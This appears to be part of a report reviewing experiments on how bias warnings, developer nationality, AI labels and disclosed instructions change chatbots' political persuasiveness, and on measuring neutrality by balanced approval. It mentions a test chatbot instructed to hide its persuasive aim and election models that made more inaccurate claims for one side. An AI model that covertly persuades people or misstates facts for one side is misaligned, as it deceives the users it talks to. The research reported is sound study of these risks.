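| Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier | If they cost more, people get fewer goods for their money |

The researchers chose topics that would not all suit one party. Anyone who picked the common belief and agreed with it at least moderately counted as holding a misconception. Of the 2,414 people in the initial pool, 93 per cent held at least one.

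The 2,144 people in the final sample each discussed one of their own misconceptions with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed the model to persuade each person of the economists' view with whatever arguments and tone would work best, while staying truthful. After three messages from each side, participants answered the original question again. The researchers scored agreement with the misconception from 0 to 4, giving a 0 to anyone who switched to the economists' statement.

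### The warnings

Just before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read a general caution that no system is perfectly neutral and that ChatGPT's answers were not definitive on contested issues.

The remaining participants read that ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed. Self-described independents had earlier been required to say which party they felt closer to. In the light version of the warning, Republicans read that the training data included a lot of left-leaning material from mainstream media, universities and progressive websites, which might bias the answers against conservative positions. Democrats read the reverse, with cable news, X and conservative websites as the sources.

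The strong version made similar claims more firmly and added details about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Adolf Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. They also saw a photograph of Altman with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised the Democratic Party. They also saw a photograph of him with Trump at the White House.

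DiGiuseppe and Robison say they used only facts and authentic pictures. But they told Democrats and Republicans opposite things about the same model, and a warning that mentions only one side's material is misleading. According to the earlier version of their article, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, they told participants at the end that research on the direction of such biases was inconclusive.

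### How much persuasion survived

ChatGPT persuaded people in every condition, but less so when they had read that it favoured the other party:

| Before the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | |
| General caution | 1.17 | 2% (not significant) |
| Light warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Strong warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The loss is the difference between the falls with and without a warning, divided by the fall without one. For the strong warning, that is (1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20, or about 28 per cent. The true figure could plausibly be from 16 to 40 per cent for the strong warning and from 9 to 35 per cent for the light one. The strong warning's effect of 0.34 points is small (*d* of about 0.22), although the conversation it weakened had a large effect.

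The strong warning had a greater effect on complete changes of mind. Among people who strongly believed the misconception at the start, 34.4 per cent of those who read no warning abandoned it, compared with 22.1 per cent of those who read the strong warning. This is a relative drop of 36 per cent.

The experiment may understate the proportion of persuasion that the strong warning removed, because everyone in it talked to ChatGPT about their misconception. The researchers picked people who agreed with a statement, so random variation in their answers could account for part of the change, as in the Afghan experiment. If scores would have fallen by 0.30 points without any conversation, for example, ChatGPT would have lowered them by only 0.90 points without a warning and 0.56 after the strong one, a loss of 38 per cent. The difference between the conditions would still be 0.34 points.

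The details about Altman seem to have added little. The strong warning reduced persuasion by only 0.07 points more than the light one. That gap could easily be due to chance, and part of it might come from the strong warning's firmer wording. A claim about training data was enough to make people resist, without any mention of who ran the company.

The general caution reduced persuasion by only 0.03 points, and the uncertainty around that estimate makes a loss of more than about 0.2 unlikely. An organiser may therefore be able to tell both sides that a model has limitations without making it much less persuasive. However, the caution also offered some reassurance, describing the training data as diverse and mentioning that AI companies try to reduce bias, so a blunter admission might have reduced persuasion more.

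DiGiuseppe and Robison compare their result with earlier research on human persuasion. In some experiments, telling people that their party's leaders disagreed with a piece of policy information did not make it less persuasive. In another, by Jin Woo Kim, evidence about the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Barack Obama signed, moved opinion by 6 percentage points under ordinary conditions. It moved opinion by only 3 points when Kim first reminded people of their party loyalties and put the evidence in uncivil language. The strong warning reduced persuasion by an amount between these results, so casting doubt on the messenger may reduce persuasion more than a leader's disagreement does, but less than open hostility does.

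### Both parties resisted

Republicans had been hearing for some time that AI was left-wing, and without a warning they were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Both warnings made this belief more common in both parties, and the gap between the parties was then no longer statistically significant.

The loss of persuasion was larger among Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.40), and the sample was too small to compare the parties well. Even a real difference would have been hard to interpret, because each party read different facts about Altman.

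The researchers found no significant sign that the warnings worked better on strong partisans, people who especially disliked the other party, or people who already distrusted AI. This is somewhat surprising, because in research on hostile media the most committed people tended to see the most bias. The difference may be that trade deficits arouse weaker feelings than a war or an election.

### Arguing back

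A warning could make a chatbot less persuasive in at least two ways. People might discount what the model writes without working out what is wrong with it, in which case they would likely write less in reply. Alternatively, the warning might set off motivated reasoning, in which people look for arguments that lead to the conclusion they want. A Democrat who believes that a chatbot discussing rent control is biased toward Republicans has a reason to look for flaws in its argument, and would likely write more and object more.

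To see which had happened, DiGiuseppe and Robison analysed 2,010 of the conversations. They had a smaller OpenAI model read two conversations at a time and pick the participant who argued more. Each conversation went through about 60 of these comparisons. They then turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that the Habermas Machine's designers used to learn people's preferences. They repeated the process to measure how dismissive people were.

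People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more than people who had read no warning. They were not clearly more dismissive, but the researchers measured dismissiveness less reliably. The results fit motivated reasoning better than simple discounting, because the warned participants put more effort into the conversation and used it to resist.

The warnings reduced persuasion even when the misconception clashed with the position of the participant's own party, as when a Republican supported rent control. Such a person could have moved closer to fellow Republicans by agreeing with ChatGPT, so loyalty to party policy does not seem to have been the motive. People may instead have been reluctant to concede a point to a chatbot they associated with the other side, much as they discount an adversary's proposal.

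The evidence for motivated reasoning is still indirect. A careful person with no party loyalty would also question a source more closely if they knew it was slanted. And people may have argued more because they were already unconvinced, not the other way around. If partisan feeling was the cause, the strongest partisans should probably have resisted most, but DiGiuseppe and Robison could not detect such a pattern.

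When a party argues at length, the mediator learns what the next draft has to address, but it gets no such guidance from a party who discounts what it says and stops paying attention.

### Willingness to use AI again

After the conversation, people who had received the strong warning also rated ChatGPT's arguments as less persuasive (*d* = −0.31), a somewhat larger effect than the warning had on their beliefs. They were less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their political and economic opinions in future (*d* = −0.20), and less supportive of politicians who use AI to look into policy (*d* = −0.24). Their general trust in chatbots fell only slightly (*d* = −0.10).

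The fall in willingness may be the most serious result for anyone planning a series of sessions, because people who changed their minds despite the warning might still decline the next invitation. But the experiment measured stated intentions, and it warned people only after they had joined the study, so it cannot show how many would have refused the first conversation.

### Models with a real partisan bias

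ChatGPT's instructions were the same for everyone in that experiment, and only people's beliefs about its bias differed. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) instead varied the instructions. They gave GPT-3.5 hidden instructions to answer as a liberal or a conservative, or left it neutral. They told the 299 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, only that they would be using an AI language model.

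In the first task, people used the model to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift as Democrats who talked to the neutral model. Republicans who talked to the liberal model had about 2.2 times the odds of a more liberal shift.

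On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model moved both parties to the right, but the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral model also moved both parties towards the liberal position, which left the liberal model little room to move them further.

In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing leftover funds between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a division, discussed it with the model and then made a final choice. On average, Democrats with the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5 points. Republicans with the liberal model cut the share for public safety by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0 points.

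All the models used similar persuasive techniques, but the conservative one put more emphasis on safety and the liberal one on fairness. A mediator could also tilt a discussion through emphasis, without stating anything false.

Fisher and colleagues found that about 54 per cent of people with a biased model noticed its bias, but their choices did not differ significantly from those of people who did not notice. This seems to conflict with the effect of DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings, but the evidence is weaker. Fisher and colleagues did not control who noticed the bias, asked about it only after the tasks, and acknowledge that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference. Their participants may also have realised too late to resist, whereas a warning gave people a reason to argue from the first message. They may also have had less reason to resist, because few people have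 a position on covenant marriage to defend.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which people wrote about a public issue while a biased AI assistant suggested how to finish their sentences. People's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice its bias or its influence. Warning people about the bias before or after the task did not reduce the effect.

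The result may differ from that of the ChatGPT experiment because a suspicious person can answer a chatbot's argument, while a suggested ending to a sentence can become part of the person's own argument. The same suggestions had less influence when shown as fixed text, which supports this explanation. This is a reason to be careful with tools that reword messages between opponents, because a warning may not protect their users.

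An openly partisan chatbot can also persuade its opponents. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

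The effect was largest among people who had opposed the model's candidate. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and Harris supporters more than 2 points towards Trump. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the model would try to persuade them.

These people did not expect neutrality, so they could not be disappointed by its absence. A source may lose less by declaring its side than by being found to have hidden it, though Lin and colleagues did not compare the two.

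In the election experiments, Lin and colleagues instructed the models to be factual, but across several countries the models made more inaccurate claims for right-wing candidates than for left-wing ones. A mediator with the same bias might present one community's case less accurately than the other's, even with identical instructions for both.

A warning of bias can therefore make people resist a model that has not changed. A slanted model can also shift the views of people who believe it is fair, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a mediator is neutral.

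### How AI companies became party-political

DiGiuseppe and Robison wrote their own warnings, but politicians and campaigners now give the public similar ones. Trump has often called AI "woke", meaning progressive on social issues, and in 2025 issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Elon Musk, a Trump ally who founded the AI company xAI, has blamed "woke" training data for a left-wing bias. Prominent Democrats have instead objected that models may reproduce society's prejudices against particular groups.

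Since the survey, the argument has shifted from the models' answers to their makers' political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump, and was its largest donor in 2025, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). He gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, which works to elect candidates who favour the AI industry. Both are super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections.

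The super PAC Leading the Future has campaigned against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or a halt to new data centres. It has spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterm elections, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*.

The donations helped inspire QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT that left-wing organisers started. By June 2026 it had 700,000 pledges to cancel, by its own count. Its organisers have also brought together more than 50 groups, including the progressive network Indivisible, to ask politicians to refuse the super PAC's money. Their campaign page, *Bleeding the Future*, refers to the super PAC's backers as "ChatGPT & Palantir". Readers may come to see the chatbot itself as a political donor.

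Brockman and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million, but around the end of September 2026 he told staff that there were no plans to pay the second half and called the matter "so much of a distraction", as Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) draws on internal messages to attribute the decision to pressure from OpenAI's employees.

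When DiGiuseppe and Robison ran their survey, most people who read no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. More people may have a strong opinion now, and each party has its own reasons to distrust the model. A warning might then make less difference than it did in the survey, but only because fewer people would trust the model to begin with.

An organiser who builds an AI mediator on a company's commercial model takes on that company's reputation and cannot control what its executives do next. Switching suppliers during a dispute might look like a concession to whichever side complained.

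### From economics to mediation

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only GPT-4.1, in one short conversation with an online sample of Americans. It was already an older model when the article appeared in October 2026. Repeated use might reduce suspicion if people found the model fair, or it might give them more chances to notice a slant. The warnings came from researchers, and the same claims might do more harm coming from a trusted party leader. A community at war would probably hear them many times from its own leaders.

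A model can persuade people more easily about economic facts because it can cite evidence and broad expert agreement. Some of the statements mixed fact with judgement, though, such as whether a trade deficit is "bad", so a sceptical participant could reasonably suspect a political slant. In a dispute over land or the return of refugees, there may be no expert consensus, and people's response to a mediator's proposal depends more on whether they trust the mediator's motives.

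Each conversation with ChatGPT also involved only one person, who could resist persuasion without affecting anyone else, whereas mediation needs the cooperation of both sides. If a rumour of bias reached only one community, its members might change their positions less than the other side did, and the other side could take that as bad faith.

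## Whether it matters who built the model

The warnings about ChatGPT were that it favoured the other party. People in a conflict may also distrust a model simply because a company from a hostile country built it. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested whether knowing a chatbot's nationality makes people resist its arguments. It found no sign that it does, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect as large as that of the party-bias warnings.

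### One model, two nationalities

In April 2026 the researchers recruited American adults, matched to the population on age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The scale had no midpoint, so everyone had to take a side.

Participants then read about a new AI model, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. Both descriptions praised the model as an achievement of its country's research. In fact, everyone talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against the participant's position for three rounds.

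The average score rose from 25.4 to 35.8, on a scale where higher scores are closer to the position the AI argued for. The rise did not differ significantly between the two labels or the two topics. Like the party-bias experiment, this one had no control group without persuasion, so some of the rise may be random variation.

The researchers excluded 40 people who did not remember both the model's name and its country, leaving 403, so inattention cannot explain the result. However, the exclusions may have made the groups less comparable. The final sample had 222 people who saw the Chinese label and 181 who saw the American one, so if the groups began at about the same size, most of those excluded had seen the American label.

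The transcripts also show little resistance to the supposedly Chinese model. Liu and colleagues used another language model to score all 1,209 participant messages. Concessions roughly tripled after the first round, whichever label people had seen. Only ten messages insulted the AI or its origin, six with the Chinese label and four with the American one. By contrast, the strong warning about ChatGPT had made people argue more.

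The researchers had expected the Chinese label to matter most to people high in collective narcissism, the belief that one's own group is exceptional and that others fail to recognise it. These people did change their minds less than others, but this was equally true with both labels.

### Trust in competence and trust in intentions

The Chinese label did make one clear difference. Before the conversation, participants rated 11 statements about the model on a seven-point scale. Their ratings measured two kinds of trust. Functionality trust is the belief that a system is competent. Human-like trust is the belief that it has good intentions and integrity, for example that it cares about people's well-being. Similarly, someone might trust an opponent's lawyer to know the law but not to give them honest advice.

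Participants placed less human-like trust in the AI when it had the Chinese label (*d* = 0.26), but their functionality trust was practically the same for both labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that people were willing to consider the arguments because they still thought the tool was competent. Participants' ratings of the AI's objectivity after the conversation did not differ significantly between the labels.

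Among people who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" model, those with more functionality trust moved further towards its position, but those with more human-like trust moved less. The researchers tentatively suggest that people who think a foreign model has sincere intentions may also think it is sincerely loyal to its country. They found this pattern only after their planned analysis had failed, and opposite results like these are common when two closely related ratings go into the same calculation.

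A mediator depends more on people trusting its motives than a debater does, since a debater can win over a suspicious audience with good evidence. In mediation, each party has to reveal what it might concede and rely on the mediator not to use that against it. People who will listen to a rival country's chatbot may still refuse to confide in it.

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, found a similar split in China, using real products. In early 2025, they surveyed 405 people who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI tools. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the Chinese model DeepSeek only slightly above ChatGPT for competence and reliability (3.58 against 3.50, *d* = 0.13). The gap was larger for emotional trust (3.44 against 3.18, *d* = 0.38), which included being willing to share feelings with the model and expecting it to understand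 one's needs.

DeepSeek's advantage was larger among people who trusted their own government. It led on emotional trust by 0.43 points among respondents with high trust in government institutions and by 0.09 points among those with low trust. This was a survey, so the models' quality in Chinese or the difficulty of reaching ChatGPT from China could also have affected the ratings, and many respondents were students. But the pattern suggests that a government in a divided country should not expect a home-grown mediator to reassure a minority that distrusts the state.

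### What the experiment could rule out

A small study can miss a real difference, so researchers use an equivalence test. They choose a margin in advance and test whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. If so, they call the groups equivalent, which means that any difference is probably smaller than the margin, though it may not be zero.

Liu and colleagues set their margin at *d* = 0.28, the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. The two labels passed the test (*p* = 0.037). Whether this result is reassuring depends on the margin's size in points, which readers can calculate from the published figures.

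The test of whether attitudes changed gave an *F* value of 137.2. The square root of this is the average change divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the average is. The rest follows from the sample size:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the average change | 10.37 ÷ √137.2 | 0.89 points |
| Spread of individual changes | 0.885 × √403 | 17.8 points |
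| Margin of the equivalence test | 0.28 × 17.8 | 5.0 points |
| A 28 per cent loss of persuasion | 0.28 × 10.37 | 2.9 points |

The number 28 appears twice by coincidence. In the margin it is a fraction of the spread, while in the last row it is the percentage of persuasion that ChatGPT lost when DiGiuseppe and Robison gave people the strong warning. A 28 per cent loss here would be only 2.9 points, well inside the margin, so the equivalence test cannot show that the Chinese label did less damage than a party-bias warning. If some of the 10.4-point rise was random variation, the loss would be even smaller and harder to detect. The experiment does show that the label probably did not halve the model's persuasiveness.

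The same method gives an observed gap of about 1.8 points between the labels, with a standard error of about the same size. The *F* value for that comparison (1.07) does not show which label did better. A true loss of 2.9 points would be easily consistent with the data if the American label did better, but unlikely if the Chinese label did.

Liu and colleagues also calculated that their data were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. But the calculation compares no effect with a wide range of possible effects, including very large ones, so it does not show that zero is a better estimate than 2.9 points. They would have needed about 1,200 participants, three times as many as they had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2.9-point difference.

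The two experiments therefore need not contradict each other. If the effects do differ, one possible reason, suggested by Liu and colleagues, is that a foreign rival may seem more remote to Americans than the other party does. Another is that the party-bias warnings explicitly claimed that the model was slanted, while the Chinese label left people to work out for themselves what a Chinese company might want them to think about social media.

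### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who ran the German survey of AI in deliberation, have since tested a different kind of information. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), they had 1,500 British adults each talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues in July 2026. The chatbot ran on a GPT-5.6 model and argued for a particular policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign. The researchers chose issues on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive in an earlier study.

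A third of participants saw no label. Another third saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, in line with European Union rules that took effect that August. The rest saw the same notice and the chatbot's instructions, which were to support a particular policy, persuade people with facts and evidence, and hide that it was trying to persuade them.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI notice. The equivalence test used a margin of 3.7 points (*d* = 0.15), stricter than in the nationality experiment, and the result fell well within it. The notice's estimated effect was close to zero and plausibly no more than about 2 points either way, so it is very unlikely that the notice reduced the rise in support by 28 per cent, or 3.5 points. People probably learned nothing new from the notice, because at least 98 per cent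 in every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) also found that an AI label made little difference compared with no label. In the study, 505 Americans rated the logic of online comments from 1 to 5. Comments with faulty reasoning scored 2.53 when labelled as AI-written and 2.40 without a label, but 3.35 when labelled as human-written. People seem to have been more forgiving of bad arguments when they thought a person had made them.

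Disclosing the instructions had a much larger effect. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as with the AI notice alone. These participants also reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative, although they were not significantly angrier. They considered the methods less acceptable and supported penalizing the campaign more heavily.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's purpose, method and secrecy together, so they cannot say which mattered most. The secrecy may well explain much of the reduction in persuasion, since people were reading proof that the campaign had meant to deceive them. The milder warning in *Just the Facts* seemed to reduce persuasion less, though that experiment could not rule out a similar reduction. A mediator instructed to find terms both sides could accept would have less to hide, but Rauchfleisch and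 Jungherr did not test how people react to such instructions.

Participants also had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot before they could move on. Some of those who read its instructions might otherwise have left at once.

The experiments measured persuasion in different ways and on different topics, so the following comparison is rough:

| What people learned | Experiment | Effect on persuasion |
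|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company, not an American one, built the model | Liu and colleagues | No significant difference; a loss of more than about half is unlikely |
| The model is biased against their party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28 per cent lower |
| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Practically unchanged |
| The chatbot has secret instructions to persuade them | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About half as much |

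A developer's identity, its alleged bias and its stated purpose are separate pieces of information, but people often infer one from another. Someone who hears that a Chinese company built a model may assume that the model favours the Chinese government. Participants in the nationality experiment had only a few sentences of information about an invented company. Real developers have reputations, so their names alone may suggest a bias.

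### Grok, Perplexity and partisan fact-checkers

Users of the social network X can tag a chatbot in a reply to ask it to check a post. Chatbots that answered these requests in 2025 included Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Perplexity, from the AI search company of the same name. Musk promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, while Perplexity had no comparable political image.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examined about 1.7 million of these requests from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

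They also ran an experiment in which 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When the researchers disclosed which chatbot had written them, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's. This is the most direct evidence so far that a real developer's name can divide people along party lines. It also suggests that a name has this effect only if people already associate it with one side, as they do with Musk's.

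Grok's and Perplexity's fact-checking records give partisans little reason to prefer one chatbot to the other. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, while the humans agreed with one another 64 per cent of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a later version of the study with 188 posts, in which one version of Grok did almost as well as the humans (57.9 against 59.3 per cent). Both chatbots were more likely to rate posts as inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts, even though Republicans were the party whose supporters used Grok most.

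He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots from the same OpenAI model, using no famous names and giving each chatbot a real political slant. One searched left-leaning news sites and was instructed to express left-wing principles, while the other did the same for the right. Both also had to cite independent fact-checkers where possible. Participants learned which news outlets each chatbot used, such as *The Guardian* or Fox News, but not that the researchers had given it a political persona.

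In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, then checked some with each chatbot and rated them again. When the chatbots were right, trust in true headlines rose by an average of 0.93 points and trust in false ones fell by 0.78. The fall in trust in false headlines did not detectably depend on how politically distant people thought the chatbot was from them. But people were somewhat less willing to accept true headlines that favoured the other side from a chatbot they saw as distant.

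In the second experiment, 293 people chose one chatbot for all their headlines. The left-leaning one attracted 89 per cent of liberals, and the right-leaning one attracted 64 per cent of conservatives. Most liberals and most conservatives thus preferred a fact-checker from their own side, even though participants in the first experiment had mostly believed either one. An organiser who counted only how many people chose a source would underestimate its influence on those who listened to it, although a mediator still has no influence on people who refuse to meet it.

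Participants' readiness to believe the chatbots sometimes misled them. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about a point in both experiments. The right-leaning chatbot was also somewhat less accurate about true headlines, getting 80 to 86 per cent right compared with 88 to 91 per cent for the left-leaning one. Two communities that each picked a sympathetic fact-checker could end up with different beliefs about the facts, without either noticing the errors.

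These results are harder to reconcile with the party-bias warnings, which clearly made ChatGPT less persuasive. One possible reason for the difference is that a list of news outlets is a milder cue than an accusation against a company. Headlines are also easier to check than beliefs about rent control or trade, and the chatbots in He and colleagues' experiments backed their verdicts with links, some to independent fact-checkers.

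### When the developer's country is a party to the dispute

China and the United States are rivals, but neither had an obvious stake in whether social media makes Americans stupid. Government surveillance was closer to a national interest, though the statement was about surveillance in general. Liu and colleagues point out that a Chinese label might matter more if the model argued about Taiwan or trade, where people could suspect it of being biased toward China. Communities in conflict would have that kind of suspicion from the start if the mediator came from the other side's country, or from a country that arms the other side.

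The experiment also took place only in the United States, and the researchers lacked the time and money to repeat it in China. Chinese participants might react differently to an American label, and people in a smaller country might distrust both American and Chinese labels. A chatbot from a country not involved in the dispute would be a useful comparison, since people often look for human mediators in such countries.

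Using the same model under both names isolated the effect of the label, but it also meant that "ZhengheAI" wrote like the American chatbots participants may already have known. A model actually built by a Chinese company might refuse some questions or describe events in its government's terms. Liu and colleagues conclude that telling people where a chatbot comes from may do little to protect them from foreign influence. That is plausible for a polite model on a neutral subject, but people might pay more attention to the label, and be better protected by it, if a chatbot's behaviour made them suspicious.

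## Neutrality as judged by both sides

Labels and warnings change what people believe about a model without changing its answers. In two large American studies, people with opposing politics judged the answers themselves. One study measured which way people thought the answers leaned, and the other measured whether people on each side approved of them. The same answer can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

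### Which way an answer leans

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured perceived slant, the political lean that readers see in a model's answer. In 2025 they asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions and showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments.

Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models tested as leaning left. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left lean in almost every model's answer, though Republicans thought the lean was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the smallest. Models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second largest, although Musk has complained about "woke" AI.

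One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that it should, because execution gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or whether the penalty deters murder, and readers saw it as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both positions and noted that the states remain divided, and readers saw its answer as neutral.

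In the Stanford study of news coverage, each camp thought the same broadcasts favoured the other, but many Democrats in this study saw a lean towards their own side. That makes the result harder to dismiss as Republican grievance. However, the questions were mostly about values, so a perceived lean does not mean that an answer was factually wrong.

When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, the answers expressed more ambivalence and readers saw less slant. Republicans then became modestly more interested in using the models. More neutral wording may do only a little to bring back people who already distrust a system.

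Such rankings also go out of date quickly. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round with models available in late summer 2025. This time people rated xAI's Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, and only Google's Gemini had no noticeable left lean. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that people had rated as unslanted.

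Hall concludes that Americans on the whole want neutral answers rather than flattering ones. That may be right, but readers may also be less likely to notice slant in an answer they agree with. Researchers have to decide which answers are one-sided before they can find out what people think of them.

### Maximum equal approval

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a neutral answer is one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. Neutrality, they argue, exists to keep the trust of both sides. They point out that an answer can have no slant and still be useless, as when a model refuses to discuss the subject.

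Let *x* be a user's question, *y* a possible answer, and Y(x) the set of all possible answers. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval that the answer gets from each side, from 0 to 1. The definition has two steps. The first keeps only the answers on the Pareto frontier, where neither side's approval can rise without lowering the other's:

P(x) = { y ∈ Y(x) : no y′ ∈ Y(x) has s₁(x, y′) ≥ s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y′) ≥ s₂(x, y), with at least one of them strictly greater }

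The second step picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides. Stray and colleagues call this maximum equal approval:

y* = the y in P(x) that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose someone asks a model whether their city should move money from the police to social services, and researchers test six answers. The scores here are invented:

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
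|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the change | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Argues against it | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Leans towards the change | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Gives the best case for each side | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Says vaguely that views differ | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 | No |
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | No |

Both sides dislike the refusal equally, so it has the smallest gap in approval, but it fails the first step because both sides prefer several of the other answers. The vague answer fails for the same reason. Of the four answers left, the one that gives the best case for each side has the smallest gap, so it achieves maximum equal approval.

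The result depends on which answers the researchers test. The refusal would have lost even if they had tested it against only the two one-sided answers, because both sides prefer their opponents' case to a refusal. But on a subject so painful that each side would rather get no answer than hear the other's argument, a refusal could be on the frontier and win.

Minimising the gap can also lower overall approval. Suppose one answer on the frontier scores 0.80 with one side and 0.62 with the other, while a second scores 0.61 and 0.64. The rule picks the second, which lowers one side's approval by 0.19 and raises the other's by only 0.02. A rule that maximises the lower of the two scores, like the bridging-based ranking that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used, would pick the first. In theory the two rules pick the same answer whenever some answer on the frontier has exactly equal approval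 from both sides, and Stray and colleagues found that the rules rarely picked different answers in practice.

### How people rated the answers

To apply the definition, Stray and colleagues built a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and immigration, and took ten real Reddit posts about each. The posts ranged from neutral questions to angry ones on either side. Five models gave their default answers to each post, with minimal instructions. One of them, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

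Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one AI answer about each. They responded to seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale that the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, and 0.75 means agreeing. Participants did not know which model had written each answer or what instructions it had received.

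These are the average approval scores, with the share of issues on which each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
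| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

The balanced answers did best, and approval of them differed between the sides by less than 5 per cent on average. The researchers had given each side the same space, but that did not guarantee equal approval, because one side might have distrusted AI more or thought the model had chosen weak arguments for its position.

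All the default answers except Grok's leaned liberal, meaning the liberal side approved of them more. The two sides approved of Grok's almost equally on average, but both liked the balanced answers better, so Grok's were on the frontier for only one issue in 20. The two sides also differed widely over Grok's answers on some individual issues. The liberal side approved more of its answers on abortion and affirmative action, and the conservative side approved more of its answers on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

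Grok's even average seems to conflict with Hall's finding that it leaned further left than its rivals. The two studies tested Grok at different times and with different questions. They also measured different things, perceived slant and approval, and a reader can recognise an answer as left-leaning and still approve of it.

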